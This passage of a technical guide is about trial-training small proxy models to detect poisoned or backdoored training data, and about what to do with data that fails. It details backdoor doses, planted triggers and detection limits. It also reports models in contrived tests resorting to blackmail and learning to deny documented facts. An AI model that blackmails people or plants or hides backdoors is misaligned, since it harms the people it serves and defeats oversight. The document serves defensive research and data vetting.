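Those sample sizes are valid only if the data is the sole difference between the two conditions. But two models trained on the same data with different seeds also behave differently, and asking them more questions does not remove that difference.

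In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. After several weeks of trying to improve the dataset, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training method. If a team checking a suspect dataset had done only the run that scored 68.7, it would probably have blamed the data.

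They estimate the number of seeds needed per condition as:

number of seeds ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference the team wants to detect, and 1.28 corresponds to a power of 90%. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. These figures are rough because three runs give a poor estimate of σ.

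Pretraining scores can vary less between seeds. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of ways to clean web data, trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two datasets. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 for each dataset. Every run on the better dataset scored higher than every run on the other. Five seeds were plenty to detect a gap of three times the standard deviation, but poison may have a much smaller effect on such scores.

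Using the same data order for both models only slightly reduces the random variation in loss between them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens and varied the starting weights, the data order, or both. The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008 when both varied, and only slightly lower when just one did. Variation of that size, equal to about 0.8% in perplexity, would hide most of the small effects that poison has on a model's loss on clean text.

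A team can work out whether to pay for more answers or more runs. With k runs per condition and m answers from each run, the standard error of the difference between conditions is roughly:

√[2 × (σ² + p(1 − p)/m) ÷ k]

With a typical bad-answer rate p of 1.5% and a σ of 0.5 percentage points, three runs per condition with 2,300 answers each give a standard error of 0.46 points. Ten times as many answers per run would reduce it only to 0.41, while four times as many runs would halve it to 0.23. The team would need about five or six runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference.

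Training many baseline models to estimate σ is expensive, but a team may be able to find its noisiest benchmarks from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A team would still need several runs to measure how much its benchmark scores vary between seeds.

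Heineman and colleagues also compared each benchmark's noise with its *signal*, the spread of scores between models trained on different data. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well whether small models would rank datasets in the same order as a 1-billion-parameter model (R² of 0.63). Averaging scores over several late checkpoints improved the predictions at little extra cost. Scoring models by the probability they gave to the right answer, as in *DataDecide*, also helped. A poison trial could also average its readouts over late checkpoints.

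### A clean result needs its own test

If the difference between the proxy and baseline models is not statistically significant, the data may be safe, or the trial may have been too small to detect the harm. The team can use *equivalence testing* to distinguish these possibilities, by deciding in advance how much harm it would tolerate and then checking whether the results rule out anything larger.

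The three baseline models in the earlier example wrote insecure programs 4.7%, 5.0% and 5.6% of the time. If three proxy models do so 5.2%, 5.7% and 6.2% of the time, the average rises by 0.6 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.4 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but whether the result is reassuring depends on how large an increase the team can tolerate. If the limit is 2 points, the result is reassuring because the whole interval is below it. If the limit is 1 point, the trial is inconclusive because the interval extends above it.

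Small trials will often be inconclusive. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines an experiment that compared two training methods using two runs of each. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the 0.01 margin for counting them as equivalent. But scores varied enough between runs that an experiment of that size would confirm equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence would require 12 runs of each.

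In the production example, 12 runs per condition use 0.05% of the production compute if each run trains on 20 billion tokens. If each run instead covers the whole trillion-token source, they use 2.3%. A poison trial may need more or fewer than 12 runs, depending on how much its own readouts vary.

### Testing many behaviours at once

A team that doesn't know what the poison does will want to test many behaviours, but each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier example of 20 readouts. With 100 independent tests at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%, and the team should expect about five. The risk is somewhat lower when the tests overlap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated six comparisons among four models that answered the same questions and found about a 19% chance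 of at least one false alarm, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 behaviours, each test would use a level of 0.05%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 5,500 answers per condition for each behaviour, instead of 2,300. The team would also need more training runs.

A less strict correction, the *Benjamini–Hochberg* method, ranks the results from most to least surprising and sets the cut-off based on the number of tests. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the team flags, which suits a trial where a person will check each flag before rejecting the data.

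Another approach is to retest whatever looks suspicious. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) studied how to find real patterns in a model's mistakes, such as a higher error rate on long documents. Their method compares each pattern with *decoys*, made by randomly shuffling the labels that mark which questions have a given property. It then checks the strongest patterns on a separate set of questions.

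In a test on shuffled errors, which contain no real pattern, any reported pattern is a false alarm. With 41 candidate patterns, the decoy method alone reported at least one 23.0% of the time, and adding the second check reduced this to 8.5%. Benjamini–Hochberg had a lower false alarm rate, at 4.6% without the second check and 1.4% with it.

The drawback was low sensitivity. When one group of questions really had an error rate 5 to 15 points higher, the decoy method with the second check confirmed the difference less than 10% of the time. These audits used only 115 to 160 questions, and the difference had to reach about 36 to 47 points for the method to find it 80% of the time.

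In a trial, the second check should use newly trained models as well as new questions. A proxy model that behaves oddly because of its random seed will probably still behave oddly on new questions.

### Planting harmless test patterns

The calculations so far show how large a change a trial can detect, but not how much poison it takes to cause a change that large. To find out, a team can plant a harmless behaviour in a copy of its data and see whether the trial detects it. For example, the team could teach the proxy model to mention a particular vegetable whenever a made-up word appears in a question, using 50, 100, 250 and 500 examples in separate runs.

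In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) developed a method of this kind for image and text classifiers, to help engineers measure how easily a training pipeline picks up backdoors without knowing which backdoor an attacker might use. They planted an artificial pattern that covered 5% of each poisoned input and always came with the same label. They designed the pattern to be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor.

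For each dataset, they trained 27 models with doses from 0.001% to 1% and plotted how often the pattern worked. The *resistance point* is the dose at which the success rate is about halfway between its lowest and highest values. They then searched for training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that would raise it:

| Task | Resistance point | Approximate number of examples | After changing the settings | Accuracy lost |
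|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photos (FashionMNIST) | 0.035% | 21 | 0.120% | 2.2 points |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 0.031% | 50 | 0.121% | 1.4 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.006% | 3 | 0.032% | 2.8 |
| Photos in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 0.004% | 51 | 0.010% | 3.3 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 0.402% | 10 | 1.566% | 1.3 |

The new settings made the pipelines 2.5 to 5.3 times as resistant. On CIFAR-10, a roughly ninefold increase in resistance lowered accuracy by 15 points, and a roughly hundredfold increase lowered it by 42 points. The more resistant settings also made the model worse at recognising a class with few training examples, because a rare class and a backdoor are both small patterns in the data.

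On CIFAR-10, four backdoors that were more realistic than the easy pattern needed 3 to 43 times as much poison, so the resistance point is a lower bound on the dose they need. A trial that misses the easy pattern at a given dose will probably miss a harder one at that dose too, but a trial that catches the easy pattern may still miss a harder one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested only small classifiers, the largest with 109 million parameters, so their doses do not apply to language models.

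A team running a trial would use this method to find settings that make the proxy model less resistant, so that it learns the planted pattern from as few examples as possible while clean runs stay stable. The production model could still use the more resistant settings.

The team should also find out why a trial misses a pattern. If the proxy model does not respond even when testers use the trigger, it has not learned the behaviour and may need more data or different settings. If it does respond, but testers who don't know the trigger notice nothing, the team needs better search methods.

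Planting a pattern at four doses, with three seeds each, takes 12 extra runs, or about 0.02% of the production compute if each run uses 20 billion tokens. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the trial catches a pattern in all three runs, the true rate could still be as low as 37% (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row. The team can reuse these results for later datasets if they are similar and the training procedure stays the same.

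### When test patterns mislead

The way a team plants its patterns can change the result. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied *canaries*, invented records containing secret codes that researchers add to training data to see what a model memorises. They asked how highly a model ranked the correct four-digit code among all 10,000 possibilities and converted the rank to:

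exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

The highest possible exposure is 13.29, when the correct code ranks first.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite emails and planted canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times. Canaries that appeared only twice left a clear signal, but the signal vanished when every canary appeared twice. A 20-billion-parameter model that learned to sort banking questions showed a similar effect. For canaries that appeared four times, the correct code typically ranked first when the data also contained more frequent canaries, but about 970th when every canary appeared four times.

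A team that planted several doses in a single run could overestimate its trial's sensitivity, because an attacker's 50 poisoned examples would not have 500 similar ones alongside them to help the model learn. Using a separate run for each dose is safer.

Other researchers have seen little interference. Wei and colleagues planted book passages, biographies and test questions together, and models trained on only one of these groups memorised it about as well as models trained on all three. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that their artificial patterns did not affect one another. The canaries that did interfere may have done so because they shared a format, so that the frequent ones taught the model to associate codes with names in general.

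The timing of canaries in training also affects how strong a signal they leave. In the Qwen model, with a constant learning rate, moving canaries that appeared eight times from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the correct code's typical rank from about 1,040th to 90th. In the banking model, when the learning rate fell during training, the late canaries left the weakest signal. A trial should therefore spread its planted examples through the data in the same way as the candidate data, and use the production model's learning-rate schedule.

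The planted behaviour must also be something the model can't copy from the prompt. When the code was visible in the training input, the banking model learned to copy it and had memorised almost nothing after 64 appearances. When the code was hidden in the input, the typical code ranked first after only 16 appearances.

These tests measure memorisation, not backdoors, and the amount of clean data may affect the two differently. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised planted text less well when they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed about the same number of documents however much clean data there was. For a team worried about backdoors, planting a harmless backdoor is therefore a better test than planting a secret code. Wei and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter model memorised text after fewer repetitions than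 a 1-billion-parameter one, in line with the experiments in which larger models were easier to poison.

### Training the production model twice

The most direct alternative is to train the full production model both with and without the source. The team then doesn't have to rely on a small model as a proxy, but the training cost doubles. In the example, the second model would take about another 10 million GPU-hours, and the team would have to train another model for each additional source it wanted to test separately.

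With only one model of each kind, the team also couldn't tell a small effect from random variation between seeds. For the price of the extra production run, it could repeat the six-run trial of the whole source about 175 times. Full retraining makes sense mainly for research on how well small trials predict production results.

A cheaper version trains two copies of a late production checkpoint on a trillion tokens, one with the source and one with trusted data. This takes 13% of the production compute. If the first copy passes its tests, the team can continue training it as the production model, so only the other copy is an extra cost. The comparison will not show how the source would have affected the model earlier in training.

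### Auditing the production model's checkpoints

Auditing avoids the cost of a proxy model. Generating 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 6% of a basic trial run. Auditing also tests the real model, which has its full abilities and was trained on all the data.

The drawback is that the team finds the problem only after paying to train on the bad data. If it audits a checkpoint after every trillion tokens and has to return to the previous one, it loses 6.7% of the production compute. A six-run trial of a trillion-token source uses 0.6%, so on compute alone it is worth running if there is at least a 9% chance that it prevents that loss. This means the chance that the source is harmful and the trial reveals it. The calculation excludes the cost of releasing a poisoned model, which could be much greater than the cost of training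 it.

An audit also has no matched baseline to show which source caused a change, and, like a trial, it has trouble with unknown triggers. But audits cost so little that a team can run them during production training as well as trials beforehand.

### Re-running part of the training

A different kind of check repeats selected steps of the production run. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes *Proof-of-Training-Steps*, a method for an auditor to check whether a developer trained on the data they declared. The developer hands over the model's weights from before and after a training step, along with the declared data and settings. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights but updates only the last layers, which saves time. If the auditor's weights differ from the developer's by more than a set threshold, the developer probably used different data or settings.

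Seddik and colleagues tested a check for undeclared poison by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on data with planted backdoors. In three of the models, checking only the final layer revealed the poison when it made up around 10% of the examples in a training step. In the fourth, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the weights shifted clearly only at 50%, though checking a few more layers improved detection. The check cost about 30% as much as ordinary training. Extra poisoned steps that the developer ran secretly were even easier to detect.

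A dose of 10% is far higher than the doses in the low-dose attacks on pretraining. It is 100 times the 0.1% used in the main experiments on command-line agents, and more than 60,000 times the dose in the largest model that learned the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents. Each of those 250 documents would usually be the only poisoned one in its batch, and its effect on the weights could be too small to detect. Nobody has tested the method at those doses or during pretraining. The method also requires the auditor to use the same hardware as the developer, and it does not suit LoRA, which leaves the final layer unchanged.

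Checking every step would use 30% of the production compute, about 50 times as much as the six-run trial of the whole source. The auditor could save money by checking random steps, but might miss the poisoned ones.

Even a perfect version of Proof-of-Training-Steps, which can catch a dishonest employee who swaps the data, would not replace a trial. If the declared data already contains the poison, the auditor trains on the same poison, gets the same weights and finds nothing wrong. A trial can detect data that was already harmful when the supplier provided it.

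## What should happen to the data after the trial?

After a bad result, the team should keep the data out of production and repeat the trial with new seeds and new questions. If the problem appears again, rejecting the whole source is usually safest, because finding the responsible examples takes many more training runs and deleting them may not help. In two experiments on fine-tuning data, deleting the suspect prompts did not remove the bad behaviour, but having another model rewrite the answers made it much rarer. After a clean result, the team can use the data, but it still has to test the production model and keep records for any later investigation.

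### Finding the bad data by halving

The obvious way to find bad data is to split the source in two, train a proxy model on each half, and then split the half that causes the problem. Suppose a supplier delivers 20,000 coding examples in 16 equal batches, and training on batch 11 makes models write insecure code. The team replaces any batches it leaves out with trusted examples, so every proxy model still trains on 20,000 examples.

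| Round | Batches in each half | Half that causes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 and 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12 and 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–10 and 11–12 | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11 and 12 | 11 |

With three seeds for each half, the search takes 24 training runs, compared with 48 for testing every batch separately. The saving grows with the number of batches. For 1,000 batches, halving takes about 60 runs instead of 3,000.

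Halving works well only if one batch can cause the behaviour by itself. Both halves will pass if neither contains enough poison to create a backdoor. They will also pass if one contains the poison and the other contains the clean examples that activate it, as in the mixtures that Clarke and colleagues studied.

The problem can also show up in both halves of a split dataset. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, poisoned an image classifier and retrained it on random subsets of the data. Removing up to half of the images had no effect on the poisoned prediction, because enough poison remained. A team that halved this dataset would probably have to keep splitting both halves.

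Leaving one batch at a time out of the full set would keep most mixtures intact, but it has the same weakness. If two batches each contain enough poison to affect the model on their own, the effect will remain when either one is removed.

### Training on random subsets

Lin and colleagues developed a method that avoids relying on any single split. They train many models on random subsets of the data, some large and some small, and measure the bad behaviour in each model. An example's *average marginal effect* is how much the behaviour changes, on average, when that example joins a subset:

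effect of example n = average of [behaviour with subset S and n − behaviour with subset S alone]

One set of models can provide estimates for every example, without a separate pair for each, because each model trains on a randomly chosen subset of the data. Suppose models trained on a certain website's pages write insecure code 9% of the time on average, and models trained without those pages do so 3% of the time. If the subsets are otherwise comparable, the website's effect is about 6 percentage points.

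A statistical method called LASSO estimates all the effects together and sets most of them to zero, assuming that only a few examples are responsible. To limit false accusations, Lin and colleagues also give each example a decoy with no influence on training. They flag an example only if its estimated effect clearly exceeds what the decoys produce by chance.

The number of models needed is roughly c × k × log₂(N), where N is the number of suspects, k is the number of culprits, and c was between 8 and 48 in the main experiments. A suspect can be a single example or everything from one user or website. The table gives some of the results, with the number of models calculated from this formula:

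| Data | Suspects | Culprits | Models trained | Flagged suspects that were culprits | Culprits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwritten characters | 3,578 users | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 users | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Larger photos | 5,025 web addresses | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |

The method rarely flagged clean data, but it often missed some of the poison. Grouping the data made the search take much less computation. In another test on Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues put 300,000 users into 300 groups and looked first for poisoned groups, then for poisoned users within them. With about 1,500 models, they found 60% of the poisoned users and wrongly flagged almost no clean ones. The version without groups had found no poisoned users by that point.

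For a trial, a team could divide its source into 64 parts. If one part is responsible and c is between 8 and 24, the search would take 48 to 144 runs. Fine-tuning runs at half a GPU-hour each would take 24 to 72 GPU-hours in total. For the trillion-token pretraining source in the cost example, the same search with a 1-billion-parameter proxy would use about 2% to 7% of the production compute, assuming the average subset is half the source. These are rough estimates, because Lin and colleagues tested only image classifiers and a small model that judged reviews.

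### Estimating the effect of an example

Attribution methods try to avoid most of this retraining by calculating how each example affected a model. One of them, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to estimate how a small change in an example's weight would have changed the model's loss. Over thousands of pretraining steps, the numbers in this calculation can grow too large for a computer to handle. Researchers can keep them finite, but according to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), they still have to retrain the model to check whether the resulting scores predict the effect of removing data. A team could use the scores to decide which parts of a source to test first.

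Reading the highest-scoring examples won't always show whether they caused the behaviour. With subliminal learning, even a correct trace may lead to lists of numbers with no visible connection to the behaviour, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out. If a reviewer sees nothing wrong with the flagged examples, the team should still retrain without them before deciding they are harmless.

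### When deleting examples does not help

A Google DeepMind team found a more serious problem with deletion, which is that filtering the fine-tuning data often worked poorly. Filtering was a natural remedy because the team had concluded in an earlier research update that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning.

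To find out why, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Engels and Nanda) compared the fine-tuning of Gemini 3 Flash with that of Ai2's Olmo 3. It studied three unwanted behaviours in the models: Gemini sometimes denied that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Olmo showed little of this, although it may have been too weak to recognise the opportunity for blackmail.

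The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still blackmailed and doubted the date. With Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, it largely stopped doing both. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have caused the difference. Distress changed little with which model wrote the answers and depended more on the choice of prompts.

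They then looked for the answers responsible. Among the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved roleplay. The researchers kept Gemini's answers everywhere else and tried two changes:

- When they deleted the date prompts, the model doubted the date about as often as before. When they kept the prompts but used Olmo's answers, the behaviour disappeared.
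- Deleting the roleplay prompts had almost no effect on blackmail, but switching to Olmo's answers on those prompts removed it.

Using Gemini's answers for just one of these groups and Olmo's for the rest also brought back the matching behaviour. A team that tested data only by deleting parts of it would have cleared the roleplay examples, even though they could cause the blackmail by themselves.

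One possible explanation is that Gemini's other answers contain milder signs of the same behaviour, so the model can still generalise from those after the team deletes the clearest examples. Replacing the clearest examples with good answers shows the model directly how to behave in that situation. Engels and Nanda were not sure whether this explained the result.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy found the same pattern in openly available models. Conmy fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model, on answers by Google's Gemma 4 to 20,000 prompts. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to about 26%. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at about 26%. Rewriting the answers to those prompts with a Qwen model reduced it to 8.7%, still about four times the Qwen model's own rate.

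In another of Conmy's experiments, on political censorship, a Llama model learned from a Qwen model's answers to deny well-documented facts about China, although a filter had found only four China-related examples among 20,000. With those four removed, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. There was almost nothing left to delete, but adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to roughly 5%.

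These behaviours came from the models that wrote the data, not from an attacker, and nobody has shown that rewriting works as well against deliberate poison. The experiments do show that deleting the examples most obviously connected with a behaviour can leave that behaviour almost unchanged.

### Identifying an unknown trait

A failed trial may show that the proxy model has changed without showing what it learned. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on this problem in *GhostBusters*, using the clean and poisoned datasets from *Phantom Transfer*. They identified the hidden trait with GradDiff, a method that does not require anyone to name the trait in advance.

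The most detailed figures available come secondhand from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary on a satirical site, and may contain errors. According to Barlark, GradDiff produced a fitting theme for each of the four hidden subjects: US politics for Reagan, devotional language for Catholicism, Soviet history for Stalin, and British spelling for the United Kingdom.

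Barlark also describes a test of how to remove a known trait. Replacing the most influential 1% of the poisoned answers with clean versions reduced how often the model mentioned the subject from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% reduced it only to 61%. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, replacing examples generally worked better than deleting them.

The conditions favoured the researchers, because every poisoned answer had a clean counterpart. A team that buys a dataset would have to create those counterparts itself. The method was also expensive to run, according to Barlark.

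### Training a model to recognise the poison

Another approach is to train a model that specialises in the poison. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) does this for image classifiers with a method called HARVEY. HARVEY relies on earlier evidence that models usually learn a backdoor more easily than the real task, so poisoned images tend to have a low loss early in training.

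HARVEY works in four stages:

1. It trains a model briefly on all the images and puts the half with the lowest loss in a suspect set.
2. It trains a new reference model on the suspect set and makes it unlearn the other images. It then uses this model to choose a new suspect set and repeats the process, so the model becomes increasingly specialised in the backdoor.
3. By the end, the suspect set also contains many clean images from the category that the backdoor targets. HARVEY recovers most of them using an earlier version of the reference model, which had not yet unlearned so much about ordinary images.
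4. It trains the final model on everything outside the suspect set.

HARVEY sorts the images by the loss C × (1 − p), where p is the probability the reference model gives to an image's label and C is a constant. It treats an image as suspect if its loss is below C/2, which means p is above one half.

In one test, 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs were poisoned. HARVEY discarded all but 73 of the poisoned ones, along with about 2,400 clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.2%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Across all the main tests, the backdoor never worked more than 2% of the time. The whole process took a little less than twice as long as ordinary training.

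HARVEY may not work for language models. Pretraining text has no fixed labels, and the poison could be much rarer than in most of these tests, where the attacker had poisoned 10% of the images. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions may not stand out in the first split, and later rounds depend on that split being roughly right.

### Remove, reject or regenerate?

Rejecting the whole source is the best default because the team then doesn't have to find every bad example. It makes even more sense if someone seems to have tampered with the data deliberately, since an attacker who planted one behaviour may have planted another that the trial did not detect.

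Removing part of the source makes sense if the team can trace the problem to a distinct contributor and the rest is hard to replace. The team should then remove everything from that contributor, including examples that look harmless. Removing only the flagged examples would be risky, because Lin and colleagues missed between a fifth and almost half of the culprits in several tests.

If the prompts are valuable and a model wrote the original answers, the answers can be regenerated. This can be cheap. Conmy paid about $3 to generate 20,000 answers for an experiment on distress, and $30 to train on them. The new answers should come from a model that does not show the unwanted behaviour. Preferably, it should also have a different base model from the production model, to reduce the risk of subliminal learning. Regeneration is less suitable for web pages or human-written examples, because their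 value may depend on who wrote them.

Once a trial has revealed a behaviour, a team could also keep the data and add an inoculation prompt that openly asks for that behaviour. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) says such methods are limited by the need to know the trait. However, Clarke and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt could become a trigger, so inoculation is a poor choice for data that someone may have poisoned.

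Cleaned or regenerated data needs a new trial. If a source contains 5,000 poisoned documents and the team removes 95% of them, 250 remain, which is enough to plant the simple gibberish backdoor. Cleaning also changes the mixture, and regenerating the data with a new author may introduce that author's habits.

The team should also limit how many times it cleans and retests the data. Suppose a trial passes harmful data 20% of the time. If the team makes five unsuccessful attempts to clean the data and tests it after each one, there is a 67% chance that at least one version will pass (1 − 0.8⁵).

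### After a clean trial

Before production training starts, the team should confirm that the data has not changed since the trial. It can do this with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. This check is particularly important for web datasets that consist of links, because the linked pages may change between the trial and the production run.

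After training the production model, the team should repeat the trial's tests on it. In Conmy's blackmail experiments, the behaviour spread to the 120-billion-parameter model but hardly at all to the models with 3 and 9 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model could not handle the test coherently, so a trial on that model would have missed the problem.

The team should also add tests that the proxy model was too weak to take, such as long agent tasks in an isolated environment. Where a trial result came close to the threshold, the team should use more test questions this time. Backdoor scanners and automated auditors can look for problems that the team did not think to test for.

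Without a matched baseline, the team may have to compare the production model with the previous release. If the behaviour has changed, the team will need records to find out which data was responsible:

| Record | Use in a later investigation |
|---|---|
| A copy of the data, its hash and its supplier | Check what the model trained on and retrain without part of it |
| The order of the training data | Find what the model trained on just before its behaviour changed |
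| A production checkpoint from just before the new source | Restart training without that source |
| The proxy and baseline models | Test them with a newly discovered trigger |
| The questions, answers, thresholds and reasons for the decision | Work out what the trial could have detected |

Keeping the proxy models is especially worthwhile. Suppose a user discovers six months later that a phrase makes the production model leak passwords. The team can try the phrase on the proxy and baseline models from every past trial. If only the proxy models trained on one source respond, that source is probably responsible. A 1-billion-parameter model takes about 2 gigabytes, so storing six from each trial costs very little.

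### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance covers record-keeping in more detail than testing. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. They recommend tracking where data comes from, recording every change in a signed log that nobody can alter undetected, and using hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. To guard against poisoned data, they suggest looking for anomalies and cleaning the data before training.

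In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an updated taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It describes RONI, the 2008 method for testing individual emails, as an early way to clean training data. For generative models, NIST discusses checking downloads against published hashes and filtering out poisoned examples, but warns that poison may be hard to find in a very large dataset.

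Neither document recommends training a small language model on new data as a routine check before production.
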